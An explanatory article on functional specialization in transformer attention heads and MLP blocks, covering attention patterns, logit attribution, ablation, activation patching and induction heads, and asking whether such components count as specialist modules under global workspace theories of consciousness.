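# Functional specialization of attention heads and MLP blocks in transformers

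## What are attention heads and MLP blocks, and how is their function tested?

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from some places in a text to others, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each place separately. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, report that particular heads and blocks do particular jobs, but how firm that specialization is remains an open question. The answer affects another open question, whether heads and blocks are stable and distinct enough to count as the parallel specialist modules in global workspace theories. Those theories explain consciousness by a small shared store whose contents reach many specialist processes at once.

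### From text to logits

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, and language models have kept most of its parts. These models split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The translation model used 512 numbers per token. Large models can use tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

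Each token position keeps one running vector from the bottom of the network to the top, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block computes its output from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at the end is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum(\text{attention head outputs}) + \sum(\text{MLP block outputs})$$

In this scheme, a component can delete an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

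An attention head moves information between positions. From the stream vector at each position *i* it computes three shorter vectors by matrix multiplication: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may draw on, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

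Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a range where the model can still learn. The matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to the full width of the stream. If the scaled scores for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the attention weights $\alpha$ are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head mostly copies from the first position. In a language model that predicts the next token, a mask prevents the head from attending to later positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine *where* the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine *what* it copies and how that content changes the stream.

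The MLP block does no copying between positions. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, it computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where *f* is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix *K* expands the stream vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), *f* acts on each of the resulting numbers, or neurons, and *V* compresses them back. These matrices are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. Geva and colleagues put the MLP blocks' share of a typical transformer's parameters at two thirds, which makes it odd that attention heads drew most of the early research.

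All the heads in a layer read the same stream vectors, and none receives another's output until the layer's attention step is over. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and it joined their outputs and multiplied them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head independently, multiplying its output by its own slice of that matrix, and adding the results. Heads are slightly less separate in most current models, which use grouped-query attention, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *HydraHead*. In this design, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values, so they choose among the same content.

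Attention heads within a layer run in parallel, but layers run in sequence. The MLP block in a layer takes as input the residual stream after that layer's heads have added to it, and a head in layer 10 can compute its queries, keys and values from anything that layers 1 to 9 wrote to the stream. This dependence makes it hard to establish what any single part does.

### Attention patterns

The easiest evidence to gather comes from looking at the attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues did this in the original transformer paper and remarked that individual heads clearly learn different tasks. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured this in BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words and has 144 heads in its base version. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most weight from a given head as that head's prediction of the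 word's grammatical partner. They scored the predictions against human annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text and compared them with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

One head in layer 8 of BERT linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the baseline, and another in the same layer linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. The gains were much smaller for other relations, such as nouns that modify other nouns, where the best head reached 70.4% and the baseline 70.2%. No single head handled syntax as a whole, and the best scored 34.5% over all relations, against 26.3% for the baseline. BERT learned these patterns without any training on grammar.

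Attention patterns can mislead, though, because a very large weight may mean that a head is contributing almost nothing. Clark and colleagues found that in the BERT head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns attend mostly to a separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. From layer 5 upward, changes in the attention to that token hardly alter BERT's output. They infer that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply.

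Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had raised a broader objection the same year, that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing the prediction. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to find out what a model has learned, and that a head that has learned a syntactic relation is interesting even if the model does not always use it. This is a fair defence of their study, but it gives up the stronger claim that the model uses what the head has learned. Attention weights show where a head copies from, but not what it copies or whether later components use it. Singh (2026) likewise concludes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, that weight patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model implements.

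### Direct contribution to a logit

Because the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Researchers call reading these terms direct logit attribution. The model rescales the stream before the unembedding, a step called layer normalization, and analysts simplify by treating the scaling factor as a constant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, since components that contribute equally to both then cancel out.

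Suppose a model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives "Paris" a logit 3.0 higher than "Rome", which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely. Head A adds 2.0 to the lead, head B adds 0.6 and an MLP block adds 0.4. Together they account for the whole lead, and head A accounts for two thirds of it. From this arithmetic we can conclude only that, on this prompt, head A wrote a vector into the residual stream that favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 2.0.

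The sum shows little else about function. The contributions of all other components total zero, but one may add 5.0 while another subtracts 5.0. Head A may have raised the logit for "Paris" or lowered the one for "Rome", and the two logits must be checked separately to find out which. Another block may have raised both logits by 4.0, and so be the reason the model names a city at all, yet it would score zero. An early head that carried the word "Eiffel" to the last position, where head A needed it, would also score zero. The sum also doesn't rule out that head A favours "Paris" after every prompt, whatever the landmark.

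Later layers can also remove output that direct logit attribution counts. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in one layer write in the direction opposite to an earlier head's output and together erase 90.7% of it. Blocking the earlier head's output from the six heads' value inputs prevented most of the erasure. Direct attribution would credit the earlier head with a contribution that hardly survives to the end of the network, and would interpret the six heads as lowering an answer's logit when they were freeing space in the residual stream.

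Attribution works best alongside a second test. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines the two for a model that fills digits into a Sudoku-style grid of rows, columns and boxes. Attribution indicated that certain heads each lower the logits of digits already present in a particular column and raise the logits of absent digits. The study then removed those heads and measured whether the logits of illegal placements rose in the heads' own regions, using other regions as the control.

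### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing its output and seeing what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces single-head ablation to a 2019 study by Paul Michel and colleagues, who set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most of them mattered little to performance. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, unlike logit attribution, ablation changes the residual stream itself, so it also removes the component's effects through later layers.

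This is why the result can differ from the ledger. The table shows the same example with head A's output set to zero, under three assumptions about the rest of the network.

| Case | Head A | Head B | MLP block | Other components | Lead of "Paris" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 | 20 to 1 |
| Head A removed, nothing else changes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 |
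| Head A removed, MLP block needed its output | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Head A removed, a later head makes up 70% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 11 to 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 70% in the last row from earlier work on self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablation. The same head, with the same direct contribution of 2.0, looks essential in one row and almost unnecessary in another.

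The results also depend heavily on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* calls zero ablation a clear test of necessity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never normally produce, so the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. It prefers to substitute the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the output with a constant that the experimenter optimizes.

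These substitutes answer different questions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on the present one. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If head A favours "Paris" by 0.5 on average over the reference prompts, mean ablation takes 1.5 off the lead where zero ablation takes 2.0. If the substitute comes from a prompt about the Colosseum, on which head A favours "Rome" by 2.0, the lead drops by 4.0 and the model now prefers the wrong city. (All three figures assume that no other component responds.)

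So an effect size means little without the reference prompts. In *Thinking Sparks!*, removing the supposed reasoning heads and removing a comparison set both cut the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 under the mean ablations that were feasible. The experimenters used zero ablation to tell the groups apart, but acknowledged that mean ablation is often better when a well-matched set of reference prompts exists.

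Coding errors can also undermine these tests. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about a natural way to code "zero out this head", which sets a block of numbers in the output of the whole attention step to zero. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by then, so this removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

### Activation patching

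Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which the experimenter saves a component's output from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

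Ablating a component harms the model if that component matters to *any* property of the sentence, for example that it is in English, that it states a location, or that it concerns the Colosseum. Patching can isolate one of these properties, because the second prompt can change that property and keep the rest fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find the components that process the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents the language. A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts.

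The direction of patching also matters. Inserting a clean activation into a run on a corrupted prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is *sufficient to restore* a behaviour. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether it is *necessary to maintain* it. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if both A and B supply their part. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupt, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If instead A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one does nothing, because the other is still clean. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the relevant information was elsewhere, contrary to what *PatchLens* says. When C needs both, A holds half of the information, yet denoising it alone changes nothing.

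Ordinary patching of a component A can also affect every later component, so it does not show whether A affects the output directly or through a later component B. Path patching, a finer variant, changes only what A sends to one chosen target.

The choice of metric can distort the results of all these tests. In the example, head A raises the lead from 1.0 to 3.0, and the probability of "Paris" (counting only the two cities) from 73% to 95%. If the lead had started at 5.0, the same increase of 2.0 would have raised the probability by only about half a percentage point. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most, but caution that a patch that simply damages the model can increase it by making the model less confident in the wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language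 Models*, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

### What "specialized" can mean

Reports that a head or block is specialized run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the component carries out the operation its label names on the relevant inputs. Attention patterns, direct attribution and denoising all provide evidence about this. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines a type of copying head purely by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens.

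Another claim is that *the job depends on the component*, so that the behaviour suffers when the component is removed. Only interventions such as ablation and noising can establish this. Either claim can be true without the other. A head with a backup does the job, although the job barely depends on it. A job can also depend on a head that doesn't do it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The model fails to give the answer without the head, but the head has nothing to do with prizes, because it copies the previous token, whatever that token is.

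The claim that needs the most evidence is that the component does little else. No test on a single task can support it. Tan and colleagues found that on one long-context retrieval task, only a few heads in a given layer contribute much to the correct answer's logit and many others are almost inactive, but a head that is inactive on that task may be active on another. Clark and colleagues found that one head in layer 4 of BERT performed best on four of the grammatical relations they tested. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions or components, is another reason to expect a component to have several functions.

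*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* identifies five heads whose removal hurts a target task. The effect persists on held-out data and is larger than the effect of removing randomly chosen heads or other heads in the same layers, which is good evidence that the task depends on these five. Removing them also hurts the target task more than an unrelated arithmetic task, but randomly chosen heads produce an equal or larger gap about 8% of the time, and about 27% of the time in a rerun with a design fixed in advance.

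## What do workspace theories require of a specialist module?

Ablation and patching can reveal what an attention head or an MLP block does, but whether the component counts as a specialist module depends on the definition of a module. Writers on global workspace theory use different definitions. Some require little more than several specialized systems running in parallel, while others also require independence or a good deal of internal computation.

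### The workspace and the processors around it

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), arguing that perception and thought depend on many specialized processors working in parallel on tasks such as face recognition and spatial orientation. Dehaene (2026), a neuroscientist who developed the theory further, explains in his lectures at the Collège de France that only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to the workspace, which has a small capacity and broadcasts its contents to all the others. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Baars held that information stays in the workspace only if the processors that receive it respond with positive feedback, so a strong signal is not enough. A processor therefore does its own work, competes to have the result broadcast, and reacts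 to what others have broadcast.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed a neural basis for the theory, in which neurons with long-distance connections link modular systems that otherwise exchange little information. In their account, information becomes conscious when attention amplifies and sustains it long enough for many of these systems to use it. They name five kinds of system that must take part: perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

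Much of the evidence for workspace theories concerns what modules can do without the workspace. In one experiment, people judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than five, just after being shown a masked number that they did not consciously see. They answered faster when the hidden number was closer to the visible one. When they had to press with the right hand for numbers above five, a hidden number above five made the right-hand response easier. Hidden numbers also produced activity in the motor cortex. So the brain had unconsciously recognized the hidden number, compared it with five and begun preparing a movement.

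In another experiment they cite, by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz, people classified a string of characters as red or green after the word RED or GREEN had appeared. The word and the colour disagreed on 75% of trials, so the word usually predicted the opposite colour. Participants who could see the word learned to use this and became faster on the mismatched trials, but they never did so when the word was masked. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a series of operations can run unconsciously if connected modules already exist for every step, but that a new strategy needs the workspace.

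Workspace theory bears most directly on access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information being available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to have an experience. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) note that most presentations of workspace theory concern access, but they treat it as a theory of phenomenal consciousness because the two may coincide. On either reading, information becomes conscious by becoming available to the modules, so a claim about access is incomplete without an account of what the modules are.

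### Four conditions, and two revisions

Butlin and colleagues turned the theory into four indicators for assessing AI systems, each more demanding than the one before:

- GWT-1: The system has multiple specialized systems that can operate in parallel. These are the modules.
- GWT-2: It has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck, and an attention mechanism that selects what enters.
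- GWT-3: It broadcasts globally, so that every module can use the information in the workspace.
- GWT-4: The current state of the system influences what enters next, so that it can use the workspace to query modules one after another and carry out a complex task.

Their example of the last condition is planning a dinner party. A person looks in the fridge, remembers earlier meals, imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get along, and then decides. The workspace holds the goal and passes queries and answers between the modules.

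The other three indicators depend on GWT-1. The bottleneck in GWT-2 exists only if the workspace holds less than the modules can collectively process. GWT-3 applies to all modules, including those that handle the system's inputs, so information must flow from the workspace back to them. A system that only passes information forward, from inputs through a workspace to outputs, can satisfy the first two indicators but not the third.

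Butlin and colleagues consider a system with more of these indicators a better candidate for consciousness, but they do not offer the indicators as a definition of it. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later article by several of the same researchers, also uses indicators to adjust confidence about whether particular systems are conscious.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini more ambitiously set out conditions that they consider necessary and sufficient for consciousness if the theory is true. They require a set of parallel processing modules whose representations compete for entry to a workspace. The workspace must maintain and manipulate these representations, then broadcast the results to "sufficiently many" of the modules. They don't require broadcast to every module because it would seem odd for a conscious system to lose consciousness when given an extra module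 that could send information to the workspace but not receive any. They keep the requirement for parallel modules because they have no strong intuition that a system would still be conscious if all of them were removed. This gives the requirement little support, since the absence of an intuition is weak evidence either way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate what they mean by a module with simulated characters built by Park and colleagues, which keep their observations, beliefs, desires and plans in a single store and use a language model to process them. They doubt that these characters contain parallel modules, and propose dividing the store into a perception module, a belief module and a module for desires and plans, each of which would process its own contents in parallel. All three could rely on the same underlying language model, so on this view modules need separate tasks and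 stores but not separate machinery.

The second, stricter revision appeared in July 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published outside responses to its study of the J-space, the set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words. The responses are collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the response from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, Butlin, Long and their coauthors restate the 2023 conditions and add that the modular subsystems must be "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". They also caution that the modular picture is contested and probably idealized even for the human brain, so a language model that fails this condition might differ less from a brain than it seems.

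### How much of Fodor's module survives

The word "module" had a stricter meaning in Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which defended the idea that many fundamentally different psychological mechanisms underlie mental life. Dehaene and Naccache cite Fodor alongside Baars for the idea of dedicated processors. Butlin and colleagues say their modules need not meet Fodor's standard.

Informational encapsulation is the most important feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* defines an encapsulated system as one that can use only its inputs and its own stored information during processing. An older edition of the entry calls encapsulation the litmus test of modularity, but notes that a system may be encapsulated from some sources of information and not others. For example, speech perception might use what the listener sees but not what the listener believes.

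Workspace theorists disagree about whether specialist modules must be encapsulated. In 2001 Dehaene and Naccache wrote that brain circuits partially reflect encapsulation. Their 2026 commentary uses stronger language, describing largely independent processors that rest on fast, parallel and encapsulated circuits. Butlin and colleagues do not require encapsulation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, where modules work largely in isolation but may exchange some information unconsciously. Strict encapsulation, in which nothing outside a module can influence its processing, would be hard to reconcile with GWT-3, which requires the contents of the workspace to influence how the input modules process what arrives.

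Limited central accessibility is the reverse restriction, on information flowing *out* of a system. Workspace theorists keep this feature but let it vary over time. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the same process can contribute to conscious content at one moment and run unconsciously at another, depending on whether attention amplifies it. Some systems never contribute, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest the brainstem's control of blood pressure as a possible example.

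Workspace theories largely keep the requirement of domain specificity, meaning that a module handles only certain kinds of information. Dehaene and Naccache point to brain areas that respond selectively to faces, and Butlin and colleagues describe systems that perform particular kinds of cognitive task. Automatic operation is less firmly required. Dehaene and Naccache include it in their account of modules, and note that face-selective cells respond even in anesthetized animals, but GWT-1 does not mention it.

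Butlin and colleagues also reject the idea that a module needs dedicated components whose functions were assigned before training. Dehaene and Naccache likewise allow for unconscious pathways that come from evolution, development or learning, and reading is one of their learned examples. A standard language model could not have modules if their functions had to be assigned in advance, because its heads and blocks get their functions from training.

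### A checklist for the evidence

Six properties recur in these accounts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss two further sets of conditions that help show where authors disagree. VanRullen and Kanai (2021) require independent specialized modules, each with its own high-level representations, while Juliani and colleagues (2022) require a workspace that can interact with a changing set of modules.

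| Property | Who requires it | Who qualifies it or leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct function | All of these authors, at least in how they describe modules | Butlin and colleagues: sharper differences between modules may strengthen a case |
| Parallel operation | Baars, Dehaene and Naccache, Butlin and colleagues, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the Eleos commentary | Dehaene and Naccache: only if processes do not make contradictory demands on the same module |
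| Substantial processing of its own | The Eleos commentary | GWT-1 and Dehaene and Naccache set no minimum |
| Some independence | VanRullen and Kanai; Dehaene and Naccache in their 2026 commentary describe it as part of the theory | Butlin and colleagues: may strengthen a case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: in their description of the theory but not in their conditions |
| Persistence as the same system | Nobody states it as a condition | GWT-4 implies it for the length of a task; Juliani and colleagues let the set of modules change |
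| Access to what is broadcast | Butlin and colleagues, VanRullen and Kanai, and the Eleos commentary, for all modules | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: for sufficiently many |

The tests described above, particularly patching and ablation, can provide evidence that a component has a distinct function. None of these authors says that the rest of the system must fail without the module, so a head could still qualify as a specialist module if another head can take over its function. However, Dehaene and Naccache describe specialized brain circuits as processing only specific types of input, which comes close to requiring that a component do little besides its specialized function.

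The Eleos commentary adds the condition that a module must do substantial processing, but does not say how much is enough. Dehaene and Naccache give no reason to expect a sharp threshold. Recognizing a face takes complex computation and can happen without attention, while working out 21 − 8 is computationally trivial and takes conscious effort, so complexity does not separate the work of modules from the work of the workspace. Under the Eleos condition, a unit that performs one simple operation would be a poor candidate for a module, though a group of such units working together might be a good one.

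Independence comes in degrees, and an experimenter can measure it by changing one candidate module and checking whether the others still work as before. Butlin and colleagues treat it as optional because they think the theory is most plausibly about the process that integrates the modules, whatever the modules' exact characteristics. Evidence that components depend heavily on one another would therefore count against a strict reading of the theory but only weaken the case under GWT-1.

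Persistence is on the list because the other properties make little sense without it. A system can't query a module several times during a task unless the module keeps its function between queries. This argument only requires the module to keep its function for the length of the task, and nothing in these accounts requires it to do so through months of further training. Juliani and colleagues go further and hold that patterns of activity across brain regions determine what counts as a module at a given time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that consciousness does not require the set of modules to change in this way, but it doesn't follow that the set must be fixed.

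Whether a module receives the broadcast depends on where one draws its boundary. According to Eleos, some computations in the traditional theory receive nothing directly from the workspace, but they take place inside modules that do. A single unit could therefore miss the broadcast without counting against the theory, provided it belongs to a larger module that receives it. In a system of many overlapping circuits, some units may belong to no such module, and Eleos says it is then less clear what global broadcast amounts to.

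## What do induction and copying heads do, and how much depends on them?

Induction heads, which are among the most studied attention heads, continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the logit of "B". Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models without MLP blocks and explained how they work from the weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier material in its input, without any change to its weights. Later experiments support Elhage and colleagues' explanation more strongly than they support this claim.

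### How two heads complete a pattern

In the sequence "A B C D A", an induction head at the last position predicts B by attending to the earlier B. Its query comes from A, which B's own content doesn't match, so it relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. Each position then contains information about the token before it, and the induction head matches its query against this information to find the token that followed A.

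| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match with a query for "preceded by A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | D | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | A (current) | preceded by D | no |

The induction head attends to position 2 and copies information about B to the last position, which raises the logit of B. These steps don't depend on what A and B are, so the pair of heads also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

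Interpretability researchers call the part of a head that chooses where to copy from its QK (query-key) circuit, and the part that determines what it copies its OV (output-value) circuit. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, write each as a single matrix:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \quad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

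In an induction head, the QK circuit gives position *j* a high attention score when the token before it matches the token at position *i*, which is called prefix matching. The OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, which is called copying. According to Olsson and colleagues, many other heads also copy, so prefix matching distinguishes induction heads.

GPT-2 shows signs of a second way to get the same result. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its *position* forward. The induction head then shifts that position by one and attends there. In both versions the induction head depends on an earlier head, so the pair is a better candidate for a specialist module than the induction head alone.

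The pair also depends on how the model represents position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses this mathematically for a two-layer transformer. If the model gives each absolute position its own vector, the previous-token head's link between neighbouring positions weakens roughly as 1/*t* at position *t*, and the model overlooks patterns late in a text. If the model instead encodes the distance between tokens, the link is equally strong everywhere.

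Wang and Sato also worked out how copying competes with what the model learned in training. In their construction, the MLP block adds to each token's logit the natural logarithm of the probability that it follows the current token in the training data. The induction head adds at most 1. Suppose B followed A earlier in the text, but in training B followed A 10% of the time and C followed it 60% of the time. When A appears again, B gets 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 and C gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the model predicts C even though the induction head correctly promoted B. Scaling up the head's output avoids this, but the example shows why one cannot judge a head's influence from its attention pattern.

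Researchers nevertheless use attention to find induction heads in large models. They feed in random tokens, which the model cannot predict from memory, repeat them, and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that should come next. In the version that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used, a sequence of 50 random tokens appears twice. The prefix-matching score is

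$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha\,(r'_i \rightarrow r_{i+1})$$

where $r'_i$ is the *i*-th token of the second copy and $r_{i+1}$ is the token that followed it in the first copy. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01. Crosbie and Shutova, who repeated the sequence four times, found that about 3% of the heads in the open model Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and that some reach 0.98.

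The prefix-matching score does not measure what a head writes. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads as heads that both match prefixes and copy, but their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes and *lower* the logit of the token they attend to, much like the copy suppression described in later work. Crosbie and Shutova argue that the score is enough for their purposes, though they acknowledge that only an analysis of the mechanism can show that a head is truly an induction head.

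### Sudden formation during training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The difference in loss was below 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability that it gives the correct 50th.

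The rise in in-context learning took place in a narrow window after a few billion tokens, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. The changes in the models' predictions also seemed to come from induction heads. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it follows "Mrs", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then.

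One-layer models never went through this change, as the mechanism predicts, because heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output. Olsson and colleagues tested the prediction by modifying the architecture so that each head's key blends the key of the current token with that of the previous one, which lets a single layer do induction without a previous-token head. The modified one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper modified models acquired it earlier than usual.

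Ablations gave the strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. Removing these heads from small models without MLP blocks destroyed almost all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLP blocks also greatly reduced it, but the blocks may interact with the heads, so Olsson and colleagues considered this result only suggestive evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in those models.

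"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports only correlations for its full-scale models, with no ablations and about 15 checkpoints per model across all of training. Other mechanisms in which one head builds on another could have formed at the same time as induction heads. The steady 0.4-nat gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens could also hide later changes, because models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, which makes the same improvement over it harder to achieve. The paper therefore presents its case that induction heads drive in-context learning as stronger for the abrupt change early in training than for the end of training.

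The other evidence from large models came from three selected heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random sequences also attends to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. Another attends to earlier examples of the same category in lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", with about 65% of its attention going to the right places. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads apply a looser version of the rule, in which the earlier text only has to resemble the current text. Induction heads would then do much more than copy, but three selected heads are too few to establish how common this is.

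### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the kind of ablations that Olsson and colleagues lacked, on Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They used few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples followed by a new case. In one task, the label "Foo" marks four-letter sequences that alternate two letters, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marks random ones. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each one's output with its average over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

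They also ran a narrower test that left the heads in place and only blocked each position from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to its own. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Intact | 3% induction heads removed | Only their induction attention blocked | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
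| One letter, then another repeated | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Mirrored letters | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs by category | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Removing random heads also hurts performance, but much less than removing induction heads. In the letter tasks, blocking only the induction attention causes 82% to 95% of the drop in performance that removing the heads causes. For word pairs, such as a fruit followed by an animal, the figure is only 57%, so these heads contribute something there beyond the attention pattern that defines them. The word-pair test also rules out literal matching, because Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the new case. On ordinary language tasks, removing the induction heads lowered performance with examples to nearly the level without examples.

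Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, made the prediction problem harder in a different way. They built sequences of random tokens from blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token "c" comes before "a" in the first block and before "b" in the second, so simple induction would attend to both continuations and could not choose between them.

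Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict sequences of random tokens in repeating patterns. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. This is a clean control, but induction heads are most likely to matter on repeating patterns like these.

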